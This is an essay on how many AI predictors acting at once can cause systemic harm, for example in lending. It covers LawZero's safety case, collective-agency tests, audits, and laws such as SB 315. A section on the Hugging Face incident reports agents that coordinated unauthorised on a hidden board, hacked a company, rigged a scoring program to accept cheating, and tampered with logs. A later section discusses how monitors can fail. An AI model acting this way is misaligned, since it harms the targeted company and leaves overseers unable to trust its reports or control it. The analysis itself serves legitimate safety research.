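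A safety rule can cause harm when many firms follow it at the same time. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, British authorities suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the market. Regulators weakened the test again in 2002 so that insurers wouldn't all have to sell shares at once. LawZero's guardrail could cause a similar problem if lenders used it. If a financial panic led every lender's guardrail to withhold its forecasts at the same time, cautious lenders might all stop lending, even though each guardrail had applied its rule correctly.

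LawZero's theorem can be correct and rents can still rise when every landlord buys the same predictor, so the theorem doesn't show that such a deployment is safe. LawZero's framework partly accounts for this, because it requires someone to establish that a deployment's total added risk stays within A_safe. If people name an unjustified rise in a city's rents as the harmful event, that total should include the effects of all the landlords' recommendations. The remaining dispute is over who has to calculate it. A predictor's developer can't do so alone, because the total depends on contracts and trading positions that the developer may never see.

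### How close these cases come to catastrophe

None of these cases comes close to catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control. The estimated rent increases are a serious cost to tenants, but courts can order changes and rents can fall again. Market crashes can do much more damage. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* describes the crisis of 2007 to 2009 as a chance to observe how falling prices and cautious selling reinforce each other. That crisis hurt people around the world, but governments could still act.

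In the bond example, the fall stops because other investors buy what the banks sell. A similar loop would cause a catastrophe only if nobody outside it could absorb the shock and people could not reverse the outcome. Critch's story of two countries with attack detectors meets both conditions. If each country raises its alert level when its forecast of an attack rises, and each treats the other's alert as evidence of a coming attack, both forecasts can climb without either side wanting a war.

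Speed would matter too. In 1987, billions of dollars of sales that the formulas required by Friday had still not been made by Monday, so anyone with the figures had the weekend to add them up. Programs that act on forecasts every second would not allow time for that.

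## How could optimization by the whole system be detected?

The funds in the 1987 crash sold by a known formula, so observers had something definite to calculate. It is harder to tell whether a population of predictors is pushing the world towards some outcome, because nobody has written that outcome down.

Bengio and colleagues say that intention is hard to establish, but that a recognisable statistical sign of it is a system reliably producing an outcome that "unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". They have a single predictor in mind, but observers could look for the same sign in a population of systems.

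Suppose 50 towns each have two bakeries but only enough customers for one, and the older bakery survives in 45 of them. If both bakeries had an even chance in every town, the older one would survive in at least 45 towns about once in 475 million tries.

But older bakeries may own their premises and survive 90 percent of the time anyway, in which case 45 out of 50 is the expected result. The calculation also treats the towns as independent, and a single rise in flour prices could have hit the newer bakeries everywhere at once. Finally, observers have to name the outcome before they look, because a search through a billion patterns would be expected to turn up about two this unlikely by luck. One of LawZero's examples of a harmful event is economic, computational or political resources becoming concentrated in a single actor beyond a set threshold. That outcome would be suitable because people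 could define it in advance.

Even a genuine sign would mean less in a population than in a single system, because selection by customers could make an outcome reliable without anyone intending it. The sign would also be absent in disasters that have no target, such as the bond crash.

### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a stricter test. They call a group a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational choices of one agent successfully predicts what the group does. Whether the members share any intentions doesn't matter. The test has four steps:

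1. **Model the members.** The model includes events, such as a bank refusing a loan, and the rules that produce them, such as the bank's lending policy. One member's rule may change when another's does.
2. **Replace the group with one imaginary agent.** Researchers give this agent a goal and specify how each change to the detailed model translates into the simpler one.
3. **Change things and compare.** The simpler model has to give the same results as the detailed one after every change on the list, and also when nobody changes anything.
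4. **Exclude empty goals.** Any behaviour is rational for an agent that values all outcomes equally. The imaginary agent therefore counts as "non-trivial" only if its rule changes when its circumstances do.

The market with one lender shows why the third step matters. It returned to about 14.3 failures a year after a bad forecast, but a limit on interest rates moved it to 11.1. An agent whose goal was 14.3 would have tried to get back there, so describing the market as having that goal fails the test.

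Jørgensen and colleagues first apply their framework to the actor-critic algorithm, in which a critic predicts reward and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A leads to a good state 70 percent of the time and action B 20 percent. The chance of reward is 90 percent in a good state and 10 percent in a bad one. The critic's predictions are

A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

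B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

so the actor picks A. If somebody swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic learns the new values and the actor switches to B. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are. The pair therefore counts as one reward-seeking agent, although the critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at a high prediction.

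They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member's rule stays fixed whatever happens to the other rules, and the simpler model keeps all the information that feeds into the group's decision. Forty banks that use the same frozen model with a fixed 10 percent cut-off meet the first condition. They stop meeting it once they retrain the model or replace vendors in response to results. So the theorem can cover a population of systems that people only copy, but it can stop applying if people retrain the systems or select among them.

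The theorem also covers less than it seems to, because a fixed rule can still respond to what it observes. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by following a rule that never changes.

In the paper's second example, Jørgensen and colleagues measured how well the one-agent description fits. They simulated 1,000 citizens across five countries, who voted on how much their country would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each change into new goals for five imaginary national agents. They compared the resulting predictions with those of a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect.

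| How each country decides | Error when each country is treated as one agent | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first method, adding up the citizens' preferences, had to fit well because it gives a national goal of exactly the form the researchers had assumed, so the success of the median vote is more informative. The failure of the random citizen method is less clear, since a better translation might have worked.

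Applying this test to a real market would take a great deal of data. The network learned from 1,000 separate changes and was tested on 500 more. A regulator might change one lending rule a year, and watching the market does not reveal how it would respond to other changes. The framework also describes systems that have settled, so it hardly applies to the five lenders whose forecasts rose every year.

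Failing the test doesn't show that a group is harmless, either. Suppose two agents have the same goal and earn 1 point if both choose left, 2 points if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. They can get stuck on left, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would never pick left, so the pair fails the test for counting as one agent, even though they share a goal.

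### How far predictions can move people

It is easier to measure how much influence predictions have than to work out whether a group has a goal. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who were among Perdomo and colleagues, wrote a later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, that separates two ways for a new model to achieve a low error:

error in use = error on the old data + (error on the new data − error on the old data).

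The previous model produced the old data. The first term measures learning, or how well the new model fits the world as it was. The bracket measures steering, or how much the model gains or loses because its deployment changed the world.

An auditor could apply this to the biased coin. On tosses made while the published forecast was 0.75, a forecast of 0.83 has an error of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the forecast it replaces. When 0.83 is the published forecast, its error is 0.183. The steering term is the difference between its two errors, −0.011, so the new forecast's whole advantage comes from its effect on the coin.

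Performative power is the most that a platform could change people's behaviour or outcomes, on average, by switching to other predictions. A platform may have this power and never use it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have measured it for web search, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results and recorded how their clicks changed. An experiment like this can try only a few of the possible changes, so it tends to give a lower limit on the platform's power.

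Measuring one firm at a time can miss the power of a population entirely. Suppose the bakery's risk of default is 6 percent if at least one bank refinances its loan and 60 percent if none does, and that all 40 banks are currently willing to refinance it. If one bank raises its forecast and refuses, the risk stays at 6 percent because the other 39 will still lend. Each bank's power over the bakery is therefore zero, but all 40 can raise its risk by 54 percentage points if they change their forecasts together.

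### Withholding forecasts at random

Once a market has settled, comparing forecasts with results will not reveal this kind of influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. When the three lenders forecast 100 failures and 100 firms failed, every check would have found the forecasts accurate.

Operators lack a record of what happens without the forecasts. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change events, from private ones, which cannot. To create a control group, operators could choose cases at random, compute the forecasts as usual, and keep them private until the results were in.

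The result depends on how much the operators withhold. If one of the three lenders stops using forecasts, failures fall from 100 to 70 in the first year and reach 25 only after the other two lenders have retrained. If all three stop, failures fall to 10 at once. A one-year trial with a single lender would therefore detect only 30 of the 90 extra failures.

Withholding forecasts about scattered firms would help check the estimates that LawZero's guardrail makes for single answers. To check the total risk of a deployment, operators would have to withhold all forecasts in whole regions, and choose regions separate enough that firms could not borrow in a neighboring one instead.

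Random withholding works best for common harms. Operators would need about 15,000 independent firms in each group to detect a rise in defaults from 10 to 11 percent with reasonable confidence. They would need more than 20 million cases in each group to detect a rise in the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million. Withholding can also do harm, for example when a hospital forecast would have prompted useful treatment.

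### Following a forecast into later training data

Operators can also trace how a forecast affects the next model if they have linked outcomes, such as the florist's default, to the forecasts and interest rates that preceded them.

With such links, an auditor could train one model on all the records and another only on records that no forecast could have affected. In the market with three lenders, the first model would forecast 100 failures, and the second, trained on regions without forecasts, would forecast 10. The gap shows how much of what the first model learned came from its predecessors' influence. Repeated training runs would be expensive for a very large predictor, so auditors might have to use smaller models as stand-ins.

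This method would miss influence that leaves no record. A supplier might hear that a bank had refused the bakery and demand cash in advance, and the bakery's closure would then look like an ordinary business failure. The method also has to start early, because if forecasts have shaped a market for ten years, the firms that would have survived without them may no longer exist.

### Tracking shared errors

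The evidence that language models share errors comes from one-off comparisons. Banks could instead report their forecasts regularly, so that an auditor could see whether their errors were becoming more alike. If the average correlation between 40 banks' errors rose from 0.2 to 0.6, their forecasts would carry as much information as about 1.6 independent ones, down from about 4.5. The auditor could warn of the change before it hurt anyone.

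But this measurement can miss a self-fulfilling error. If every bank puts the bakery's risk of default at 60 percent and refuses to lend, and the bakery then defaults because it can't borrow, their shared mistake looks like a fairly good forecast. Auditors should therefore also measure correlation in the control group, or on test cases whose answers they already know.

They also need to compare what banks do. The ten banks in the bond example would have sold together even if their forecast errors had been quite different, as long as they all followed the same rule about losses. A high correlation shows only that mistakes in a market will be widespread, not that the market is moving towards any particular outcome.

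### Recording why versions survive

LawZero's rule that auditors must be able to check how the scaffold makes its choices could extend to choices between predictors. Developers, vendors and banks would log each choice, recording the alternatives, the measure used to choose between them, and whether that measure depended on results from deployment.

They would also need to preserve the versions they dropped, since otherwise nobody could tell how the remaining versions differed from them. With both, an auditor could use the Price equation to check what the market was selecting for. Suppose three versions have equal shares, and steering improves their accuracy by 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Over a quarter, the first loses 5 percent of its customers, the second keeps the same number, and the third gains 5 percent. If the versions themselves don't change, the average improvement from steering rises from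 0.0100 to about 0.0103. One such quarter could be luck, but ten in a row would be good evidence of selection.

The log would be less useful for traits that nobody thought to measure. The reasons recorded in it could also be misleading, because a bank that switched vendors for higher profits might write down "better service".

### Group records in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI systems used a shared message board without permission and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills and meant them to work separately. The systems were agents, not goal-free predictors. Investigators could understand their behavior only by reading the group's records together.

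METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what outside investigators found at OpenAI. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked there for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used the board. The agents also worked together for days to make the test's scoring program accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

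Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, draws on METR's report to describe how the group worked. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They developed conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop, assigned work to one another, and handed unfinished projects to successors. One important coordinator, though not the main one in the attack, had inherited its files from an earlier agent.

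A single agent's transcript could contain a clue, as when one agent wrote, "We should obey collective." But nobody could have learned from it how many agents were involved, or that projects continued after the agents that began them had gone. Grinbaum argues that an agent's original task is not enough to explain what it did, and that investigators also have to reconstruct the commitments and conventions it took from the board. Lee and colleagues suggest that platforms develop audits of whole groups in case agents cooperate to get around a safety filter.

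The incident is not evidence that goal-free predictors would organise themselves like this. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes such behaviour largely to reinforcement learning. He argues that reward-seeking agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate. Requirement 3.36 is meant to keep a predictor from ever having that reason.

Investigators of the incident could study the agents' messages and transcripts in one place because OpenAI ran the tests. Forty competing banks have no common archive, and their predictors would leave no conversation to read, so investigators would need a combined record of every bank's forecasts, decisions and results. The attempts to tamper with logs are also a reason to store this record where nobody under investigation can change it, since a bank might have a motive to alter it even though its predictor should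 have none.

An investigation would take time even with access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident like this should establish whether separate copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months. In the OpenAI case, the investigators had roughly 1,300 long transcripts, too many to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI systems. Grinbaum notes that these systems were sometimes too sympathetic to the agents they were examining.

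### Predictors as monitors

A goal-free predictor might be better for investigating this, because it should have no bias toward other AI systems and nothing to gain from clearing them. Auditors could give it the banks' combined records and ask how likely such a rise in loan refusals would have been if no bank had used forecasts. They could also ask how likely a credit crisis is if all 40 banks use the predictor, and how likely it is if none does.

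But if the monitor learned from the same data as the predictors it watches, it would tend to miss the same things. Suppose the banks' predictors overlook 100 hazards, 40 because of random training errors and 60 because nothing in the shared data points to them. A monitor trained separately on that data might catch 36 of the first group and none of the second. If developers tested it only on random errors, they would conclude that it catches 90 percent of the hazards the predictors overlook, when it catches 36 percent.

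Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a similar problem, collusion between debaters, which can cause AI debate to fail. In this safety method, models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Goal-free monitors would have no reason to collude, but a shared blind spot could make them approve the same mistake.

A monitor's warnings are themselves predictions that can change what happens. If a monitor warns publicly that banks are about to cut lending, each bank has a reason to cut first. Auditors could keep the warning private, but it would affect the market as soon as they acted on it.

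Selection is a problem for monitors too. A bank that pays for every false alarm will prefer a monitor that seldom raises one, and after several changes of supplier, the only monitors left may be those that raise the fewest alarms of any kind. Auditors could counter this by planting known hazards in the records and scoring monitors on how many they find, though this only tests for hazards the auditors have already thought of.

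The simplest protection is some monitoring that doesn't rely on a predictor. If bakeries close twice as often in regions with forecasts as in similar regions randomly chosen to go without them, a clerk can find this by counting closures. The count wouldn't show why it was happening, but it could reveal a problem that the predictors miss.

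## What rules and institutions could act on a population of predictors?

LawZero's safety case rules out choosing among predictors by their effects. This makes it hard to respond if a clerk finds that more bakeries close where banks use forecasts, because the obvious responses, withdrawing the predictor or ordering its developer to train a better one, both involve such a choice.

### Withdrawing predictors because of their effects

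Bengio and colleagues say that the ban covers selecting predictors because they would make some outcome "occur or fail to occur", and it has no exception for good intentions. They are writing about how developers train predictors, but a regulator could select predictors in the same way if it repeatedly withdrew them after bad results and developers based new ones on those that remained.

The regulator can withdraw only the predictors whose harm it can see. Suppose 10 of 100 predictors are harmful, and the harm from 8 of them shows up in official statistics. Withdrawing those 8 leaves 2 harmful predictors among 92, so the harmful share falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But if developers copy the survivors and the regulator repeats the process many times, any trait that keeps harm out of the statistics will spread.

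The cost to LawZero's guarantee depends on how often the regulator does this. Let δ again be the chance that one training run produces a dangerous predictor, and let *k* be the share of predictors that the regulator keeps. At worst it keeps every dangerous one, so

P(dangerous, given that the regulator kept it) ≤ δ/*k*.

Withdrawing half of all predictors can therefore at most double the risk. If the regulator does this for 20 rounds, and developers build each round's predictors from the last round's survivors, the factor could reach 2²⁰, about a million. A bound of 1 in 5 million would then become about 1 in 5. If the regulator withdraws only 1 predictor in 20 each round, the factor after 20 rounds is at most about 2.8. If developers train every new predictor from scratch, the factors don't multiply. So a regulator can withdraw predictors occasionally and keep a useful guarantee, but constant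 withdrawals could destroy it.

Retraining raises a similar problem. A regulator could require the next dataset to include the florist's default and the forecast that preceded it, because the safety case allows such records. But it could not order developers to keep retraining until defaults fell, because that would select the final predictor by its results, even if each training run had followed the rules.

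### Leaving the choice of predictor to fixed data

The safety case allows the scaffold to respond to consequences if it uses explicit, audited criteria, as the guardrail already does. Developers could therefore use only fixed data to choose predictors, while regulators respond to harm by changing the scaffolds, the number of users or the permitted uses.

In the market with three lenders, failures rose from 10 to 100 a year. A regulator could leave the predictor alone and limit how much lenders may raise interest rates in response to a forecast. If this cut each lender's response from 0.3 to 0.1, failures would settle near 14 a year. Allowing only one lender to use forecasts would also bring failures to about 14 a year. Under either rule, no one chooses a predictor for what it causes.

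In an emergency, the regulator could order all vendors to make their scaffolds withhold forecasts of a certain kind. A general order would favour no vendor, whereas suspending only one would send its customers to its rivals. Developers could also retire each version on a date fixed in advance, however well it had performed.

This approach fails if the predictor itself is dangerous. If it consistently underestimates a harm, a stricter guardrail threshold may not help. Auditors may find the flaw with fixed tests, and the safety case allows choices based on those tests. But if the first sign of the flaw is real damage, the regulator should still withdraw the predictor, even though this slightly weakens the guarantee, and require developers to train its replacement from scratch.

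Limits on use can also select among predictors by accident. If the regulator bans forecasts in refinancing decisions, a vendor that specialises in refinancing may go out of business, and its dataset and prior may disappear with it. Vendors could reduce this effect by selling predictors separately from scaffolds, so that a ban on one use would not end a whole line of predictors.

Finally, the approach requires control over every scaffold, but anyone with a copy of the predictor can write a new one. Hammond and colleagues warn that regulators may struggle to restrain open-source systems after their release.

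### Measures that cover many firms

Hammond and colleagues expect private firms to do too little about such risks on their own, because each firm would pay for precautions that mostly benefit others. The following measures would share the burden:

| Measure | Intended effect | Main cost | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk budget | Limits the added risk from all users together | Banks lose some useful forecasts | Industry regulator |
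| Staggered retraining | Prevents every firm from changing its model at once | Some firms use outdated models | Industry regulator, or a vendor with many customers |
| Labels on data that forecasts influenced | Helps later models separate a forecast's effects from other causes | Record-keeping and loss of privacy | Industry regulator or credit registry |
| Limits on correlated use | Keeps some decisions independent of the common forecast | Those decisions may be less accurate | Industry regulator |
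| Incident reporting | Brings evidence from many firms together | Firms disclose sensitive information | Legislature |
| Competition law | Stops firms from using a shared forecast to act as one | Slow, expensive cases | Competition authorities and courts |

**A shared budget** needs someone to track the total. British mortgage rules show how this might work. Since 2014, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has sought to limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15 percent of new mortgages. At first the limit applied to each lender, but in 2025 the committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed it as long as the share across all lenders stayed near 15 percent.

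A regulator can count mortgages but can only estimate the risk they add. If each bank's own guardrail estimated how much of the budget the bank had used, banks would prefer guardrails that gave low estimates. The estimates would have to come from a predictor that the banks did not choose. A public body should also keep the record of how much each bank has used. If banks showed one another their planned lending instead, they could end up coordinating it, which is close to what the Justice Department alleged about landlords who used RealPage.

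**Staggered retraining** can stop a market from swinging back and forth. When the five navigation apps all updated at once, their forecasts swung further each day. If they all start by forecasting 20 minutes and only one updates each day, the actual delays are 10, 13, 15.1, 16.6, 17.6, 18.3 and 15.8 minutes, and soon settle at 16. In this example, taking turns works for any number of apps, as long as each one's influence is below 1.

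Having the five lenders update their forecasts one at a time does not help, because the forecasts reinforce one another. The yearly rate of failures still goes from 25 to 29.5, 35.4, 43 and 52.8, and keeps rising. A regulator therefore has to know whether forecasts reinforce one another before it chooses this remedy.

Labels mostly benefit whoever trains the next model, so the bank that pays for them has little reason to be thorough. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build infrastructure that earns them money but neglect tools for monitoring and reporting, which may justify public support. They also recommend recording how systems depend on one another. One proposal is to use "ecosystem graphs", which map which products rely on which datasets and models. In the lending market, such a graph could show that 40 banks that use five vendors depend on two datasets.

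**Limits on correlated use** could include a cap on each predictor's share of the market. With a cap of 25 percent, banks would need at least four predictors among them. But if the correlation between the predictors' errors was 0.6, the four would provide only as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

A rule could also keep some decisions away from predictors. Suppose each of the 40 banks lets loan officers decide a random 10 percent of applications without seeing the forecast, and the officers approve half of them. If every forecast is against the bakery, it has a 5 percent chance of a loan at each bank. If the officers judge independently, its chance of getting at least one loan is about 40 percent after ten applications and 87 percent after 40. One loan is enough to keep the bakery open in the earlier example, so this rule could prevent many closures while leaving nine-tenths of decisions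 unchanged.

Incident reports work when a single firm can recognise an incident. If each bank normally sees 100 defaults a quarter, a rise to 105 is well within ordinary variation, so no bank would report it. Across 40 such banks, the same 5% rise, from 4,000 defaults to 4,200, would happen by chance less than once in a thousand quarters if defaults are independent. Regulators would therefore need routine counts from every bank as well as reports of unusual events.

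**Competition law** already applies to groups of firms, but it generally requires an agreement, a merger or a dominant firm. Banks that each buy an honest forecast and separately refuse the bakery a loan usually haven't broken it. The law can also hinder safety measures. If competing banks agreed to limit their use of forecasts, they might need an exemption, because the agreement could reduce lending.

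Lawsuits leave a similar gap. Hammond and colleagues point out that liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care. They suggest that joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full damages from any one responsible party, could help when several systems cause harm. But the bakery would first have to show that a bank had acted carelessly. Each bank could reply that it had used the best available forecast and that its refusal alone would have made no difference.

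### What existing rules cover

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most promising definition of systemic risk. It covers risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The harm may come from a model's reach in the EU market or from its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

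The harm may therefore be society-wide, but developers assess it one model at a time. That works fairly well for identical copies. If one general-purpose predictor served every bank in Europe, its developer would have to consider the copies' combined effect, but if 40 developers each sold a different predictor, each would assess only its own. These duties would not apply at all to a model that only scores loans, because it is not general-purpose.

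Testing several models together could fill some of this gap. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the results could guide regulation, as evaluations of single models already do under the Act. But rival developers would have to coordinate their tests and may not want to reveal commercial secrets. Government AI safety institutes could help arrange the tests.

Illinois has gone further than other American states on AI audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law requires leading AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to hire outside auditors who check whether they follow those plans. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the annual audits begin in 2028 and that neither California nor New York requires them. New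 York's bill originally required audits, but the legislature dropped the provision after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

Each audit covers one firm and that firm's own standards. The underlying definition of catastrophic risk applies to one model, which must "materially contribute" to mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, an autonomous attack or an escape from its developer's control. Bakery closures are far outside this definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the definition also excludes harm a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The developer of an honest predictor could argue that the banks' scaffolds caused the damage, and the scaffolds' vendors could blame the banks.

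SB 315's reporting rules would help more with sudden accidents than with slow changes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Regular reports could reveal slow changes that no single incident would, but these cover only each developer's internal use.

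The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Newsday (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order lets developers submit their most advanced systems for national security checks lasting up to a month before release. These checks apply to one model at a time, before anyone can see how people will use it.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for technical controls inside each company, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a common testing method.

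The accord therefore **applies to one firm at a time**, and nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could become a forum for risks they share. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the event without signing. The accord also has no role for the banks, landlords and hospitals that use the models, although their decisions determine most of the effects described here.

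### Financial supervision as a model

Parts of financial regulation already apply to the whole system. The Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to look for threats to the British financial system, even when every bank seems sound on its own. That duty led to the mortgage limit, under which a lender may have to turn down a loan it could safely make, because too many lenders are making similar ones.

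Stock exchanges have another tool of this kind, the circuit breaker, which Hammond and colleagues mention as a possible model for AI. American exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The rule applies regardless of who is selling or why, so it would also cover a crash caused by honest forecasts.

A circuit breaker for lending would be harder to design. Share trades pass through exchanges that can halt them, but no central point handles all loans. A pause in lending also does more immediate damage than a pause in trading, and could close the bakery by itself. When refusals rise too fast, a better rule might be to suspend automatic refusals and send those applications to loan officers.

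Financial supervisors have powers that AI regulators would need to copy. They license firms, can demand data from all of them, and can restrict one firm to protect the rest. But they still lack data on how AI affects market correlations. Outside finance, often nobody has such powers. Landlords and navigation apps, for example, have no equivalent of a central bank monitoring their combined effects.

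### Why Bengio wants governance as well

Bengio does not expect companies to choose safe systems just because they exist. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, he writes that safety work at companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. Shareholders also put pressure on executives, who fear that a rival or another country will get ahead.

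He also doubts that governments will pass sufficient regulation in time, "even while the companies ask for it". So he urges the companies' employees to leave, and presents LawZero, which has no shareholders, as an alternative. This supports working on technical and political solutions together, because a safe predictor gives regulators something they could require, but without regulation a company may still sell an agent that earns more.

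Bengio worries mainly about AI agents that escape human control, but the same competitive incentives would apply to organizations that use honest predictors. For example, a bank that limits its use of forecasts may lose business to one that does not.

Be Giant's article about LawZero, *How to keep AI in check?*, argues that regulation alone cannot control AI, because a technical problem needs a technical foundation. It says that Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to return control to the people who use and deploy AI, instead of leaving it with a few companies. This aim conflicts with a shared risk budget if every bank may choose its own threshold and definition of harm. One compromise would let banks set stricter limits than the regulator's but not looser ones.

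### The danger of a powerful regulator

A regulator that held every bank's forecasts and could restrict their use would have great power over the economy. A government could use that power to cut off credit to its opponents, or to decide that only harms to its supporters count. Bengio should take this objection seriously, since he considers a seizure of power more likely than loss of control.

Central rules can also cause the problem they are meant to prevent, as the solvency test for British insurers nearly did. If every bank must follow one definition of harm and one monitor's estimates, a mistake in either affects all of them.

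Legislatures could reduce both dangers by having one body hold the combined records, another set limits, and a court hear appeals. The limits could apply to quantities, such as how far forecasts may affect interest rates, so that no official decided which firms got loans. Public rules with expiry dates would make abuse easier to notice and mistakes easier to correct. But these checks would slow the regulator, which matters if automated systems can do serious damage in minutes.

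### Whether competitors would comply

Firms have a reason to break even a good rule. Suppose each of 40 banks gains $1 million by ignoring a limit on forecasts, and each violation costs every bank $100,000. A bank that ignores the limit gains a net $900,000 from doing so, whatever the others do. If all 40 ignore it, each loses $3 million.

If the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $4.5 million to make violations unprofitable. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 315 caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of that size would not deter these banks, let alone companies worth hundreds of billions.

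A rule can work even if some firms don't comply. If one of the three lenders stops using forecasts, 75 of the 90 extra failures eventually disappear. With five lenders, at least two must stop for the market to settle, and three must stop to get the same result. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how many firms have to comply.

National borders make some harms harder to regulate than others. A country can require a licence from any bank that lends to its bakeries, wherever the bank has its headquarters. But in Critch's story of two countries with attack detectors, the dangerous loop runs between the two governments, and neither has the authority to license the other's army.

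Bengio compares the situation to 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic weapons under international control. He says the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Hammond and colleagues also call for coordinated international oversight, but note that it has been slow to develop for AI. A narrow agreement on attack detectors might be easier to reach than general oversight. Each country could promise that no forecast will trigger a strike without a human decision. If only one country kept the promise, it would still help by removing one of the two automatic responses.
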